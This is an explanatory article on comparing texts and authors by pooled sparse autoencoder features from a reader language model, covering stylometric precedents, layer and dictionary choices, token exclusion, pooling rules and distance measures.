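# Comparing Texts and Authors by Their Sparse Autoencoder Features

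## Sparse autoencoder features and the idea of a feature profile

Before making a prediction, a language model turns text into numbers that carry information about the text's language, subject and tone, and sometimes the author's age or nationality. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts these numbers into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, in which many entries have a meaning that people can describe. Researchers first built SAEs for language models to study the models, but some now use them to study texts. They condense the lists for each document into one vector, then compare documents, authors or AI systems by their vectors. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has long made similar comparisons using counts of common words.

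### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. It gives every token a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's vector. This running total is the residual stream. Activations are the numbers a model computes for a token, whether in the residual stream or in neurons, the individual units inside a layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers use information from earlier tokens, the vector for "bank" halfway through the stack differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

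Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the usual explanation for why single activations are so hard to read, which is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles and therefore interfere only a little. However, *Mechanistic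 Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with one clear meaning can sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones, possibly because the most frequent or important features get a neuron of their own.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a way to find those directions. It attaches to one place in a finished language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and takes the activation vector x of each token as its input. It then computes two things:

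f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc and the vector b_enc are learned in training. The function σ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f is longer than x. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, for example, summarises early work that turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The second line is the decoder, which computes x̂, an approximation of x, from f. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and x̂ is a sum of these directions weighted by the entries of f. A feature is one entry of f together with its direction.

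Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss as small as possible. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second is the sum of the sizes of all entries in f, so every active feature adds to the loss, and λ sets how much this term counts relative to the first. Training therefore favors explaining each token with a few features, which works only if each feature captures something that recurs across many texts. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should capture. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common variant that drops the second term, keeps only the K largest entries of f, and sets the rest to zero.

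In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65 percent of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2 percent in the smallest.

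Training produces features that are numbered but not labelled. Since there are too many to inspect by hand, a language model usually writes the labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show the labelling model ten random phrases on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not, and ask for a description of what the first ten share, such as "mentions of dogs". Peng and colleagues explain that one can check a label by having a language model mark whether the concept is present in new texts, then measuring how well the marks agree with the feature's values.

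Templeton and colleagues checked a few features more closely by having a stronger model grade about a thousand activations of each. Strong activations fitted the feature's label very well, but weak ones fitted it less closely. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. So a high value is decent evidence that a concept is in a text, while a zero is much weaker evidence that it is missing.

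### One reader for everybody's texts

An SAE produces one list of feature values, f, for each token, but comparing texts requires one list per text. Pooling reduces each feature's values across the text's tokens to a single number. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum. The mean is another option, and the choice affects what the result measures. The vector of pooled values is the text's feature profile. An author's profile combines the profiles of several texts in the same way.

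The model that processes the texts is the reader model. It need not have written any of them, because it can compute activations for any text, whether a person or another model wrote it. Jiang and colleagues say this departs from the usual purpose of an SAE, since "we are interpreting *data*" and the model serves as an instrument. They ran the answers of ten chat models through one open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features at its fiftieth layer. If all the profiles come from the same reader model, layer and SAE, they lie in a shared feature space, where entry 40,000 stands for the same feature in every profile. If any of the three differs, the entries no longer correspond.

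A feature profile depends on the SAE used to make it. Jiang and colleagues' SAE learned its features from a million chatbot conversations. About 4,000 of those features had no label available, possibly because the company that released the SAE had removed many features for harmful content. The profiles will not show differences between texts that fall under these unlabeled features.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight novelists, using 643,041 tokens of each novelist's books. They measured how well each model predicted books it had not seen. The model trained on a book's own author always predicted it best. They then used the prediction errors to map the eight novelists in three dimensions. The result is elegant, but an error score measures only how far apart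 authors are, without identifying which features of their writing differ. To find out what the models had learned, the team had to retrain them on texts with the function words masked, then on texts with the content words masked, then on parts of speech alone. Adding a ninth novelist would also require training a ninth model, whereas a single reader model would only need to process the new author's text once.

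### Word counts, Delta and Biber's dimensions

Most of this procedure is older than language models. In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted 70 function words, words like "the", "of" and "and" that carry grammar and hardly any subject matter, to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed *Federalist* papers. Long lists of common words became the standard material of the field, and in 2002 John Burrows turned them into a distance with the name Delta. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, write it as

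Δ(T₁, T₂) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(T₁) − zᵢ(T₂)|

where n is the number of words on the list and zᵢ is the frequency of word i in a text, minus its average in the whole corpus, divided by its standard deviation there. If "upon" stands two standard deviations above average in one novel and one below in another, it adds 3 to the sum. Every text is then a point in a space with one dimension per word, and because Delta is a sum, Pronin and Kazartsev can break any distance down into the contribution of each word. A feature profile is the same kind of object with other columns.

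Principal component analysis reduces such spaces to a two-dimensional plot. It finds the weighted combination of counts along which the texts vary most, then the next such combination independent of the first, and uses the two as axes. Craig's *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies* applies this to 25 Shakespeare plays, using their 12 most common words. The first axis accounts for 33 percent of the variation and the second for 19 percent, whereas by chance each of the twelve axes would account for about 8 percent. "I", "you", "is" and "it" gather at one end of the first axis and "of", "and" and "the" at the other, which Craig interprets as a contrast between dialogue and description. All the history plays in the sample fall towards the descriptive end, while the comedies and tragedies are mixed together.

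The method is still in use, and its results depend on what one counts. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) plots *Frankenstein* beside works by Mary Shelley, her husband Percy and her father William Godwin. When the plot uses the 300 most frequent words, *Frankenstein* groups with Mary Shelley's other novels. When it uses the 1,500 most frequent three-character sequences, the novel is still far from Percy's work, but it is no longer clear whether it is closer to Mary Shelley's or Godwin's.

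In 1988 Douglas Biber went beyond word counts and counted 67 grammatical features across 23 registers (varieties of language tied to a situation, such as conversation or news). He found six dimensions along which the features vary together, including one that runs from involved to informational language. Craig points out that the strongest of these dimensions resembles his own first axis for Shakespeare. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) used Biber's list to compare seven open models with human writing in five registers, and found that all of them deviated from it. Which model came closest depended on the register and was not determined by model size.

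### What SAE features add, and what they cost

A count of the word "great" is the same whether the writer is pleased or sarcastic. An SAE feature's activation depends on context, so SAE features can in principle capture tone, stance, genre and the speaker's situation without anyone defining these beforehand. Dense embeddings, the ordinary text vectors from neural networks, also depend on context, but their individual coordinates have no assigned meaning. Jiang and colleagues tested whether feature labels are good enough to recover a known difference. They had one model answer the same questions in different tones and looked for the features whose frequency differed most. For the casual tone, the top feature was slang and informal speech. For the "organized" tone, one of the top features was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which is related to the known difference but not the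 same. On a scale where 1 means the same as the known difference and 0.5 means related, the top five features averaged 0.8.

SAEs can be less accurate than simpler methods when the concept of interest is known in advance. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, and a classifier built on SAE features did no better than one built on the raw activations. In the other, by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting whether a text contained one of 500 given concepts. Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original activations. They argue that SAEs are useful when the task is to discover a concept that isn't known in advance.

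If they are right, the method is better suited to describing how two writers differ than to identifying which of them wrote a particular letter. Word counts or a plain classifier may well identify the writer just as well. Anyone can also check a word count, such as how often each writer uses "upon", without a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of labels written by another model.

### Gwern's proposal

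*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an essay by Gwern, discusses "truesight", the ability of language models to infer facts about a writer, such as age, sex or identity, from a short passage. Prompting a model for its guesses gives only a lower bound on this ability, because the model may not state everything its activations contain. Gwern suggests treating the SAE activations on a text as a fingerprint, or as DNA. Geneticists used twins to estimate how much of a trait depends on genes long before they could identify the genes, because they knew how closely the people they compared were related. Texts also have known relations, such as the same author, the same prompt or the same family.

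The first step is to take one author's texts on many topics and either average the features or keep those that are active in most of the texts. This should weaken or remove features for particular subjects and leave what the model infers about the author. The second step is to check reliability by having one person answer the same prompt on different days. The person has not changed, so any difference between the samples is noise, and the amount of noise limits how much one sample could reveal. The third step is to take a known fact about the author, such as age, and plot how accurately the model infers it as the amount of text grows. This shows how much text is needed and whether accuracy levels off.

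Gwern also proposes fixing the features of author X in place while the model predicts text by author Y, and measuring how much worse the predictions get. This would quantify how much inferring the author improves the model's predictions.

Gwern proposed all of this without running an experiment, and the figure of about 0.01 bits per character in the text is illustrative. Some steps look harder than they sound. Averaging removes a subject only if the author sometimes writes about something else, so Melville's profile would probably still include the sea. The reliability check also needs other people to answer the same prompt, because a profile that reflected only the prompt would be perfectly stable.

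The closest thing to an actual trial, *From Genes to Tokens* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026), uses words instead of sparse autoencoder features. It borrows the method geneticists use to link single genes to diseases, treating word frequencies as the genes and authorship as the trait. Pronin and Kazartsev test 5,000 words one by one, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, and find 221 associated with H. G. Wells. Shuffling the author labels produces far fewer. The list includes "anyhow", which looks like a habit of style, and "empire", which may only reflect what Wells wrote about. Pronin and Kazartsev say a later version should control for genre and period, among other things.

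### A question about texts and a question about a model

One can ask whether and how the texts in a map of feature profiles differ. One can also ask whether the reader model itself distinguishes the writers, and whether that distinction affects its predictions. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes a move from interpreting a model in isolation to using it to study the texts that shaped it, which is a move from the second question towards the first. Gwern is mainly interested in the second.

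Feature profiles can separate two writers' texts without showing that the model represents either writer. Suppose the profiles of two newspaper columnists separate cleanly. The cause could be fifty small features for semicolons, contractions and rhetorical questions, each useful for predicting the next word, with nothing in the model that corresponds to either columnist. The analyst pools the features and computes the principal components outside the model, which never computes an average over forty columns or an axis through them. Craig raises the same doubt about his Shakespeare plot, asking whether such an axis is a stylistic reality or an artifact of the method. Word counts also separate Mary from Percy Shelley without a language model, so separation by itself cannot be evidence of a category inside one.

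Evidence about the model has to come from changing something in it. For every feature they examine, Templeton and colleagues assess separately whether the concept is present when the feature is active and whether raising or lowering the feature changes the model's behaviour as expected. Gwern's swap of one author's features for another's would test the second. If two authors overlap on a map, that doesn't prove the model fails to distinguish them, because the model could represent who is writing along a direction that the SAE failed to capture.

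## From tokens to one vector per text or author

To build a feature profile, the analyst has to choose the reader model, the layer, the SAE, the passage length, which tokens to count and the pooling rule. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from related tasks, such as classifying texts, searching them, or steering a model (adding a direction to its activations while it generates text), and some of it does not apply to comparing authors.

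### Reader model and layer

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, varied more of these settings than most studies. They used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, plus a 9-billion-parameter version with extra training to follow instructions. Google had already released SAEs for all three. The team pooled each text's features and used them to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives every feature one weight. The tasks included detecting toxic messages and harmful prompts, and identifying the intent behind a bank customer's question. The scores are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

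The larger readers did better, with average scores above 0.85. But in predicting whether the 9-billion instruction model would answer a question correctly, features from the smallest reader, the 2-billion model, worked nearly as well as the 9-billion model's own, and sometimes better.

Training a model specially for a comparison can make its features less useful on texts from other sources. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* compared two classifiers built on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. For one, the team first trained the model to tell AI-written from human text. For the other, they left the model and Google's SAEs unchanged. The specially trained model did better on texts like those in the training set, with an F1 of 97.5 percent against 91.4, but worse on a test set from other sources, with 76.1 against 88.9. A general model is therefore the safer choice for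 a map, which is meant to show differences that nobody has trained the model to find.

Middle layers usually score slightly higher. With the 9-billion-parameter base model, Gallifant and colleagues scored 0.759 on multilingual toxicity at layer 9, 0.794 at layer 20 and 0.766 at layer 31. They suggest that the middle layers balance grammar and meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues also found that layer 20 was best for ordinary classifiers. Jiang and colleagues used layer 50 of an 80-layer model, somewhat past the middle. The differences are small, though, and none of these tasks is about authorship. Punctuation habits could well be easier to find in earlier layers.

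The AI-text detectors avoid the choice by joining the features of four layers into one long vector. This is a drawback for a map, because a trait that appears at all four layers takes up four or more coordinates and so counts several times in any distance between texts.

### Dictionary width and training data

An SAE's dictionary can have from 16,000 to several million features, and more is not clearly better. When Gallifant and colleagues went from about 16,000 features to 65,000 or 131,000, the average score fell in every configuration. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that the number of features hardly mattered, while SAEs with more active features per token did better. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, however, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried three SAEs for imitating a user's style, and the one with a dictionary 8 times as long as the activation vector did moderately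 worse than the two with dictionaries 64 times as long. Different groups had trained the three SAEs, so dictionary size may not be the cause.

A plausible reason to be cautious with wide dictionaries is that they tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. Each narrow feature is active less often, so its pooled value is mostly noise when there are only a few passages per author.

The texts used to train the SAE seem to matter more. For the AI-text detectors, the team trained Google's general-purpose SAEs further on texts from the detection task, without changing the reader. F1 rose from 88.9 to 92.2 percent on the test set from other sources but fell from 92.3 to 91.8 on a second outside test set. The difference was clearer when the team kept only features whose labels predicted their activations well. F1 on the first set then dropped to 80.9 with the general-purpose SAEs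 but stayed at 92.2 with the adapted ones. So the adapted SAEs had more features that were both useful and easy to describe.

The content of the features changed too. The most predictive features from the general-purpose SAEs mostly concerned topic and source, such as HTML attributes and the standard wording of software licences, while the top feature from the adapted SAEs was active on phrases AI models use to decline personal questions. Someone comparing Victorian novelists with an SAE trained on chatbot conversations has the same problem as someone using the general-purpose SAEs here, and probably a worse one.

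The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. In five of their models, between 47 and 63 percent of features had a close match in another run. Retraining an SAE therefore produces a different feature space, where a difference that rests on a single feature may not appear.

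### Length and number of passages

Jiang and colleagues used only texts under 2,048 tokens because of a limit in the service that ran their SAE. Even without such a limit, it is better to split a novel into passages, because treating it as one text hides how much the author's writing varies. The pooling formulas below show why the passages should all be the same length.

Each passage should also go through the reader on its own. Otherwise, the tokens of the second passage carry information from the first, and the two are no longer separate samples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) separates neighbouring chunks of a document by restarting the position count for each chunk and blocking attention to the previous one. This leaves the opening tokens of every passage with almost no context, which is one reason not to make passages very short.

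It is unclear how many passages are needed to represent an author. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who build a profile from a user's earlier texts and add it to the activations of Meta's Llama 3 8B, so that the model writes more like that user. They score the output with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the words and their order match what the user wrote. For news headlines, the score was 13.11 without personalisation, 15.83 with a profile built from one earlier text, 15.76 with three, 16.40 with five, 15.89 with eight and 16.21 with ten.

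One text thus gave most of the benefit. But headlines are short and alike, and a rough profile may be enough to steer a model in the right direction. Telling two similar essayists apart is harder. Even if one passage gives a good estimate of an author's average, it can't show how much the author's writing varies.

### Tokens to leave out

Software usually runs several texts through a model at once and adds meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. An attention mask records which positions hold real tokens. If the analyst forgets to apply the mask when pooling, the average includes the padding.

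This happened in *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a small study of GPT-2 that looked for a "specialist" feature for each of seven categories of text, including Python code, mathematics, web addresses and conversation. It used 70 texts, ten per category. A feature's score for a category was the number of texts in the category on which it exceeded a set strength, minus the number of texts outside the category on which it did so. A category had a specialist if its best candidate scored above zero. The first run found almost no specialists.

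The code had averaged activations over all positions, including padding. Padding tokens had activations near zero, so they lowered the averages of short texts most. For example, if a feature averages 2 over a text's 20 real tokens, adding 80 padding tokens lowers the average to about 0.4, and a difference in length looks like a difference in content. With padding excluded, five of the seven categories had a specialist at layer 6, and all seven had one by layer 10.

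The code's second mistake was to average the raw activations before passing them through the SAE. The order matters because the encoder turns negative numbers into zero. If the encoder computes 3 for one token and −3 for another before zeroing negatives, encoding first gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. Averaging first gives 0, so the feature looks inactive. With both mistakes corrected, every category had a specialist at all four layers.

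The counts are weak evidence because the texts were few and synthetic, four of the categories had scores of only 1 or 2, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work that relies heavily on language models. The two mistakes are arithmetic errors, however, and would distort any profile. Averaging first is correct only for an SAE trained on averages. *Beyond Token Scale* trains one this way, so each chunk of text gets one sparse list and needs no pooling afterwards.

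The first token causes a different problem. Many language models produce enormous values there, called massive activations, which are largely the same regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 97 percent of the variance in activations in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 3 percent when the first token was excluded. The SAE had 62 features that reconstructed this direction and were active almost exclusively on the first token. Only 3 percent of these features recurred when the SAE was trained again.

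Delisle and Tan were studying how to evaluate SAEs, but their result also matters for profiles. For example, a feature with a value of 500 on the first token and 0 everywhere else would average 5 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.5 in a text of 1,000. On a map, this feature would sort texts only by length. Its maximum would be 500 for every text, which would not separate texts or authors and would hide any activity on later tokens.

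Dropping the first token solves this for Llama but not for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the one direction still holds 99.7 percent of the variance. For Qwen, the analyst can drop the features that point partly along that direction. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 such features per model, about 1 percent of those in use. They also suggest a more thorough remedy, removing the direction from the activations before training the SAE.

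The last choice is how to handle the prompt frame, the instructions, questions and turn markers around a text. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a method for catching unsafe output, pools only over the tokens of the model's response. Chen and colleagues likewise let the model read the assignment but average only over the user's own words. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) pools the prompt and the solution separately and keeps both vectors.

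Leaving the frame's tokens out of the pool does not remove the frame's influence, because activations on later tokens depend on all the text before them. An answer to a question about divorce will probably activate some divorce features even in sentences that never mention divorce. The frame should therefore be identical for every text or omitted from all of them.

### The pooling rules

Let f_i(t) be the value of feature i on token t, and let n be the number of tokens that remain. The common ways to reduce the n values to one are:

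mean_i = (1/n) Σₜ f_i(t)

maximum_i = the largest f_i(t) over all t

last_i = f_i(n)

share_i = (number of tokens with f_i(t) > 0) / n

yes/no_i = 1 if any f_i(t) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Some studies use the sum, which is n times the mean. For the share and the yes/no rule, a cut-off above zero often makes sense because weak activations match a feature's label less closely than strong ones.

Two ten-token texts show how the rules differ. In one, a feature has a value of 8 on one token and 0 on the rest. In the other, it has a value of 0.8 on all ten.

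| Rule | One token at 8, nine at 0 | Ten tokens at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.8 |
| Last token | 8 or 0, depending on where it falls | 0.8 |
| Share of tokens | 0.1 | 1 |
| Yes/no | 1 | 1 |

If the feature stands for anger, the first text has one outburst and the second shows mild irritation throughout. Most readers would call these different styles, but the mean is the same for both, a weakness that *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out. The yes/no rule also fails to separate them. The mean and the share together do, because dividing the mean by the share gives the feature's average strength when active, which is 8 in the first text and 0.8 in the second.

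*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) finds that averaging token vectors loses less information than one might expect in modern text encoders, the networks that produce dense embeddings. But those networks are usually trained with the averaging step in place, so they can adapt to it. An ordinary SAE is trained on single tokens, so its training does not adapt it to averaging.

The maximum and the yes/no rule have a more serious drawback, which is that they depend on length. Suppose a feature is active on 1 percent of tokens, independently of one another. The chance that it appears at least once in n tokens is

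1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 100 tokens and over 99.9 percent for 1,000. An author who writes short letters would seem to lack the feature in a third of them, while an author of long chapters would seem to have it always, although both use it at the same rate. In real texts the activations of a feature come in clusters, which lowers these percentages, but longer texts still give it more chances. The same goes for the maximum, since a larger sample tends to contain a larger extreme.

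The mean and the share do not drift with length in this way, but they are noisier in short texts. For the same feature, the share has an expected value of 1 percent at any length, but its standard deviation is about 1 percentage point in a text of 100 tokens and 0.3 in one of 1,000. Short texts will therefore scatter more widely on a map even if one person wrote them all. Comparing passages of equal length solves both problems.

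Last-token pooling makes sense because each token in these models can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. *Follow the Features* (2026) used it for this reason when selecting training examples by their SAE features. It did slightly better than mean pooling on one benchmark, with 2.24 against 1.96 percent, and practically the same on the other.

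The argument is weak for comparing authors, because the last token also reflects how the text happens to end. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which mostly used last-token features, found a single feature that separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones fairly well but was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

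### Why the evidence on pooling conflicts

Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over tokens, and for some tasks then reduce it to yes or no, because they want to find texts that have a given property. One clear instance of sarcasm makes a text partly sarcastic, but a mean over 2,000 tokens would make it hard to detect. Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for personal style. In their comparison, the model has to write titles for research papers as a particular researcher would. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. The last row comes from their main experiment.

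| How the style vector was made | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the raw activations, no SAE | 0.4403 | 0.3829 |
| Mean of the SAE features | 0.4620 | 0.4064 |
| Maximum of the SAE features | 0.0308 | 0.0299 |
| SAE features of the last token | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| No personalisation | 0.4433 | 0.3880 |

The table does not fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that averaging is essential for capturing consistent style. A vector with no information about the user should score about the same as no personalisation, or a little lower. Taking the maximum scores less than a tenth as much as no personalisation, and using the last token scores almost nothing, so the model had stopped writing usable titles.

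The likely reason is that the method decodes the pooled features into a direction in the model's activation space and adds this direction while the model writes. The decoder only scales and adds fixed vectors, so decoding the mean gives exactly the average of the SAE's reconstructions, which resembles an ordinary activation. The maximum combines the peak values of all features that were ever active in the user's texts. No token has so many features at their peak at once, so adding the decoded maximum probably overwhelms the model's own computation. It is harder to explain why the last token fails, but if a user's texts end in a full stop or an end marker, its features may push the model to stop writing.

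None of this affects a map, because the profile is never fed back into a model. The table does show that the mean of the SAE features carries some information about the user, though the gain over no personalisation is modest, at 0.018 in ROUGE-L.

Gallifant and colleagues tested pooling without steering. They summed each feature over all tokens and trained classifiers on either the sums or a binary version, which set a feature to 1 if its sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features of each token before summing. The binary version with all features did about as well as the best alternative and took less computation, so they recommend it as the default. But whether a feature passes the cut-off depends on the length of the text. A feature that averages 0.005 per token passes in a 300-token text but not in a 100-token one.

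They compared the results with two baselines. One was a bag of words, which counts the words in a text regardless of order and gives rare words more weight. The other was a classifier on the raw activations of the last token. SAE features scored above 0.8 and beat both on most tasks. When they varied the amount of training data for the toxicity task, the yes/no features scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and the raw activations between 0.80 and 0.85.

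In their detailed table for the same task, however, the SAE features have no consistent lead over the raw activations. At layer 20 of the base model, the SAE features score 0.794 and the raw activations 0.792. Across the three layers of both 9-billion-parameter models, with the texts in their original languages, each method scores higher in three of the six comparisons, and the largest difference is 0.014.

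The baseline was also at a disadvantage, since the SAE features came from all tokens and the raw activations from only one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets when they used last-token features, and on 19.6 percent of a sample of 60 datasets when they used the maximum over all tokens. When the baseline also used all tokens, through a weighted average with weights the classifier learned, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of SAE features had come from using the whole text.

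*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that this result need not contradict that of Gallifant and colleagues. The two studies also differ in feature selection, classifier and baseline, so pooling alone cannot explain the gap. A proper comparison would keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same and vary one thing at a time.

Results from other tasks are just as mixed, but they form a rough pattern. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to search documents, found that the sum did slightly better than the maximum, and proposes that this is because repeated weak activations are also evidence. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used raw activations to detect environmental, social and governance content. The maximum was best for the social and governance tasks, and the last token was best for the environmental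 one.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) shows that the best pooling rule can depend on what is being pooled. The task was to detect invented answers, and the features came from a small trained network instead of an SAE. On raw activations, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings. When the network processed each token before pooling, the maximum did better in all twelve. A plausible explanation is that a single coordinate of a raw activation has no meaning of its own, so its largest value isn't meaningful either.

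The maximum is useful for checking whether something occurs anywhere in a text, while the mean or the share measures how much of it there is. For author profiles, the mean or the share is the better default because style is mostly a matter of how often a writer does something. Nearly every writer uses semicolons and makes jokes, but some do so more often than others. Concatenating the mean and the maximum, as *Teach the Way It Thinks* does, also captures rare but telling moments, but it doubles the number of coordinates.

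### From passages to an author

The simplest author profile is the average of the author's passage profiles, but there is more than one average. Chen and colleagues add up a feature's values over every token the user has written and divide by the number of tokens:

A_i = Σₖ nₖ m_i(k) / Σₖ nₖ

where m_i(k) is the mean of feature i in text k and nₖ is that text's length. Long texts dominate this profile. For an author with one novel of 200,000 words and ten stories of 5,000 words each, the novel makes up 80 percent of it. The alternative is to average within each work first and then across works, which gives the novel one eleventh. This is usually the better choice when the profile should describe the author and not the longest book. However, it gives a short and perhaps untypical story as much influence as the novel, along with all the noise of a small sample.

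With either average, a single passage can dominate the author profile. Suppose a feature for whaling averages 50 in one of twenty equally long passages and 0 in the rest, while a feature for ironic asides averages 2 in each of the twenty. The profile then has a value of 2.5 for whaling and 2 for irony, although only irony recurs across the passages.

Gwern's suggestion of keeping the features that are active in most of an author's texts would remove the whaling. To apply it, one records whether each feature is active in each passage and keeps those active in, say, at least half of the passages. This rule ignores how strongly or how often a feature is active within a passage. It also keeps a feature active in 51 percent of passages and drops one active in 49 percent, though the two are almost equally common.

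Passage length also matters here. A feature active on 0.5 percent of tokens appears in about 39 percent of 100-token passages and 99 percent of 1,000-token passages, again assuming independence. The same author would therefore have different "typical" features depending on how long the passages are. Features that are active in nearly everybody's writing, such as those for ordinary punctuation, would count as typical of every author and so wouldn't help tell authors apart.

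Each author should also have a similar number of passages. An average over two passages is much noisier than one over fifty, so authors with little text tend to end up far from the others by chance. The problem is worse with the maximum over all of an author's passages, because adding passages can raise the maximum but never lower it.

All of these rules discard the variation within an author's writing. A writer who is always moderately formal and one who alternates between stiff official reports and slangy letters may have the same average formality, and a single point per author would put them in the same place. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that this loss matters. They group each user's past assignments by wording and compute a style vector for each group, in addition to the overall profile. Without the group vectors, the score on paper titles fell from 0.4300 to 0.4099, which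 suggests that the users wrote somewhat differently from one kind of assignment to another.

The analyst can easily remedy this by storing each feature's standard deviation across passages alongside its average, or by keeping every passage as a separate point. Suppose two authors' averages differ by 1 on some feature. If the standard deviation for each author is 0.2, the difference is clear in almost any passage, but if it is 3, their passages largely overlap. A map with one dot per author would show the same gap in both cases.

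## Measuring distances and drawing a low-dimensional map

Once every text has a profile, the analyst has to decide when two profiles count as close. A small invented example shows how much depends on this. Two authors, A and B, each write one text about gardening and one about law. The SAE has only four features, and mean pooling gives these profiles:

| Text | Plants | Legal terms | Long clauses | Direct address |
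|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-garden | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A-law | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B-garden | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B-law | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Plants and legal terms reflect the subject, while long clauses are a habit of A's and addressing the reader as "you" is a habit of B's. Real profiles have tens of thousands of coordinates, and few are this easy to interpret, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Cosine, Euclidean distance and Jaccard similarity

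Cosine similarity compares the directions of two profiles p and q and ignores their lengths:

cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

Here ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. All four profiles have length √20. A-garden and B-garden share only the plants feature, so their cosine is 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8. A-garden and A-law share only the long-clauses feature, so their cosine is 2 × 2 / 20 = 0.2. Texts with neither subject nor author in common have a cosine of 0.

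A shared subject thus counts four times as much as a shared author, only because the subject features have a value of 4 and the author features a value of 2. In most SAEs, a feature's value measures how far it moves the reader model's activations, and a human reader might not notice a trait that moves the activations a lot.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two profiles:

d(p, q) = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

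Euclidean distance gives 2.83 for the same subject, 5.66 for the same author and 6.32 for neither, so the order is the same. It is misleading when texts differ in overall strength. Suppose A writes another gardening text, three quarters of which is a price list that activates none of the four features. Its profile is (1, 0, 0.5, 0), which is 3.35 from A-garden, so it is further away than B-garden. The cosine between A's two gardening texts is 1, but it would also be 1 if the second text contained only a faint trace of plants and long clauses, so a very weak signal can look like a perfect match.

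Jaccard similarity compares yes/no profiles by dividing the number of features active in both texts by the number active in at least one. A-garden and B-garden share one feature out of three, and so do A-garden and A-law. Both pairs score 1/3, so subject and author now count equally.

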